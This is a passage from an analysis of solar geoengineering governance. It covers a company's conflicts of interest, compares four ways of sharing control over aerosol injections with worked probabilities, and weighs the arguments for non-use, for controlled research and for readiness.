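Three of the four people behind this proposal work for a company that would benefit if governments required manufactured particles. They call deployment premature and say that many forms of governance could use their tools. They repeated the case for measurement in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, December 2026).

*SRM Governance Horizons* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2025) reports that Stardust aims to have a proprietary system ready for deployment by 2030. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust's investors are betting that governments will pay for such technology as the world gets hotter. This gives the company a financial reason to favour deployment, even though a fair research programme must be able to conclude that nobody should deploy. Patents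 and trade secrets could also keep outsiders from checking the particles, and a monitoring system built around one company's product would make it hard to change supplier.

Private money may still produce useful instruments sooner than governments would. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring open designs, putting a public body in charge of the hidden labels and paying for tests by laboratories with no stake in the product.

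### Four ways to share the override

Even perfect measurements would not settle who may change the order. After a large eruption, for example, operators might have to cut injections within weeks, while some governments suspected a rival of exaggerating the danger.

| Arrangement | What happens if parties disagree in an emergency |
|---|---|
| One operator state | The operator decides. Others can protest, impose sanctions or start their own programme |
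| Treaty body | The last approved order stays in force until enough members agree to change it |
| Keys held by several states | The order changes only if enough key-holders consent |
| Automatic rules agreed in advance | A preset response begins, and the parties argue about whether the conditions for it were met |

A single operator could respond fastest, but other countries would have no reliable way to stop it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Yahav and colleagues think a powerful state would have the technical ability to act alone, but doubt that its programme would survive politically for decades.

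A **treaty body** would have more legitimacy, but its delays could be harmful. If its members could not agree to cut injections after a volcanic eruption, the full injections would add to the eruption's cooling. The body might not need unanimity, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against it. But a country that lost a vote on aerosol could still leave the treaty and inject aerosol from its own aircraft.

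With **several keys**, release equipment would accept a new order only if enough states had digitally signed it. Suppose five states hold keys and each has a 90% chance of approving a necessary change, independently of the others. The change goes through 59% of the time if all five must sign, and 99% of the time if any three are enough.

The rule for stopping matters even more. Suppose each state has a 2% chance per year of trying to end the programme for domestic political reasons. If any one state's key is enough to stop it, the chance of a stop within 50 years is over 99%. If three states must try in the same year, the chance is about 0.4%. Allies would often act together, so the second figure is too low. Keys also control only equipment built to require them.

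**Automatic rules** would determine what happens when members cannot agree. For example, the last approved schedule could continue for a year, after which the cooling would be phased down by 0.02°C a year unless members renewed the programme. A government that blocked renewal to win a concession would cause a gradual loss of cooling instead of a termination shock, so its threat would be weaker. Separate rules could cut injections after an eruption once two independent satellites had measured its particles. As with load shedding in Spain, a preset rule could be wrong for an unforeseen emergency, so some group would still need the power to suspend it.

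It is probably best to make automatic rules the default and require three of five keys to depart from them. The right to stop should change as the programme grows. While the programme masks less than about 0.4°C of warming, the warming after a sudden stop would stay within the rate that Parker and Irvine suggest as a limit, so any participating state could safely be allowed to halt it. Above that level, a single state should be able to force a review or a phase-down but not an immediate halt. States would have to agree to all this before the first flight, but the players in the simulations could not agree on even a basic framework.

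### Rule it out, research it or get it ready?

Many researchers think the right number of keys is zero because nobody should build the system. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that hundreds of researchers have signed, opposes treating such technology as a policy option and calls for an end to public funding of its development. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents a legal argument for this position by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues:

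1. International law requires states to take precautions against serious harm, which ordinarily means holding back until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.
2. For solar geoengineering, only deployment on a full scale could supply that evidence.
3. Gathering the evidence would therefore impose the risks it was meant to assess, so states should not develop, test outdoors or deploy the technology.

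The second step is largely right about regional climate, where even a trial big enough to cool the world by 0.1°C would reveal little for years. It is weaker for particle formation and transport, which small releases can test. The first step is also disputable, because going without SAI in a rapidly warming world carries serious risks too. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that aerosol would add new risks while making it easier to keep emitting.

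There is some evidence for that last worry. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former adviser to President Trump suggests embracing the research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. Someone with political connections therefore already sees this use for the research, though one adviser's pitch does not show that research reduces emissions cuts overall.

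Supporters of controlled research want to learn more without committing to deployment. A UN Environment Programme working paper from May 2026 concluded that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but called continued research under global oversight prudent. The gates in Reflective's roadmap follow similar reasoning. SAPEA acknowledges the fear that research creates momentum towards use, but adds that research can also rule out methods or make people more reluctant to use them. The outcome will depend on whether anyone can stop research at a gate when researchers, funders and governments want to continue. At present, only a national government or a funder could do so, because no global body has the power.

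People who want the option ready sooner argue that emissions cuts are coming too late. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on climate interventions in Iceland in October 2026. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at Renaissance Philanthropy organised the summit, said the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which existing climate policy could lead to a safe future. The Federation of American Scientists says that ice sheets or ocean currents might pass tipping points before emissions cuts take effect. Aerosol could begin to lower temperatures within months, which no plausible emissions cut could do.

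This is a good reason to start research early, but it doesn't suggest that governments would have a tool they could use in an emergency. Gruener estimates that even reaching a decision on a slowly growing programme would take at least ten years. Preparing aircraft and factories would also look much like preparing to deploy, and in the Queen Mary exercise, suspicion of secret programmes alone ended the talks. A government that wants the option ready would therefore need to let its rivals inspect the preparations, including the software that would issue the orders.
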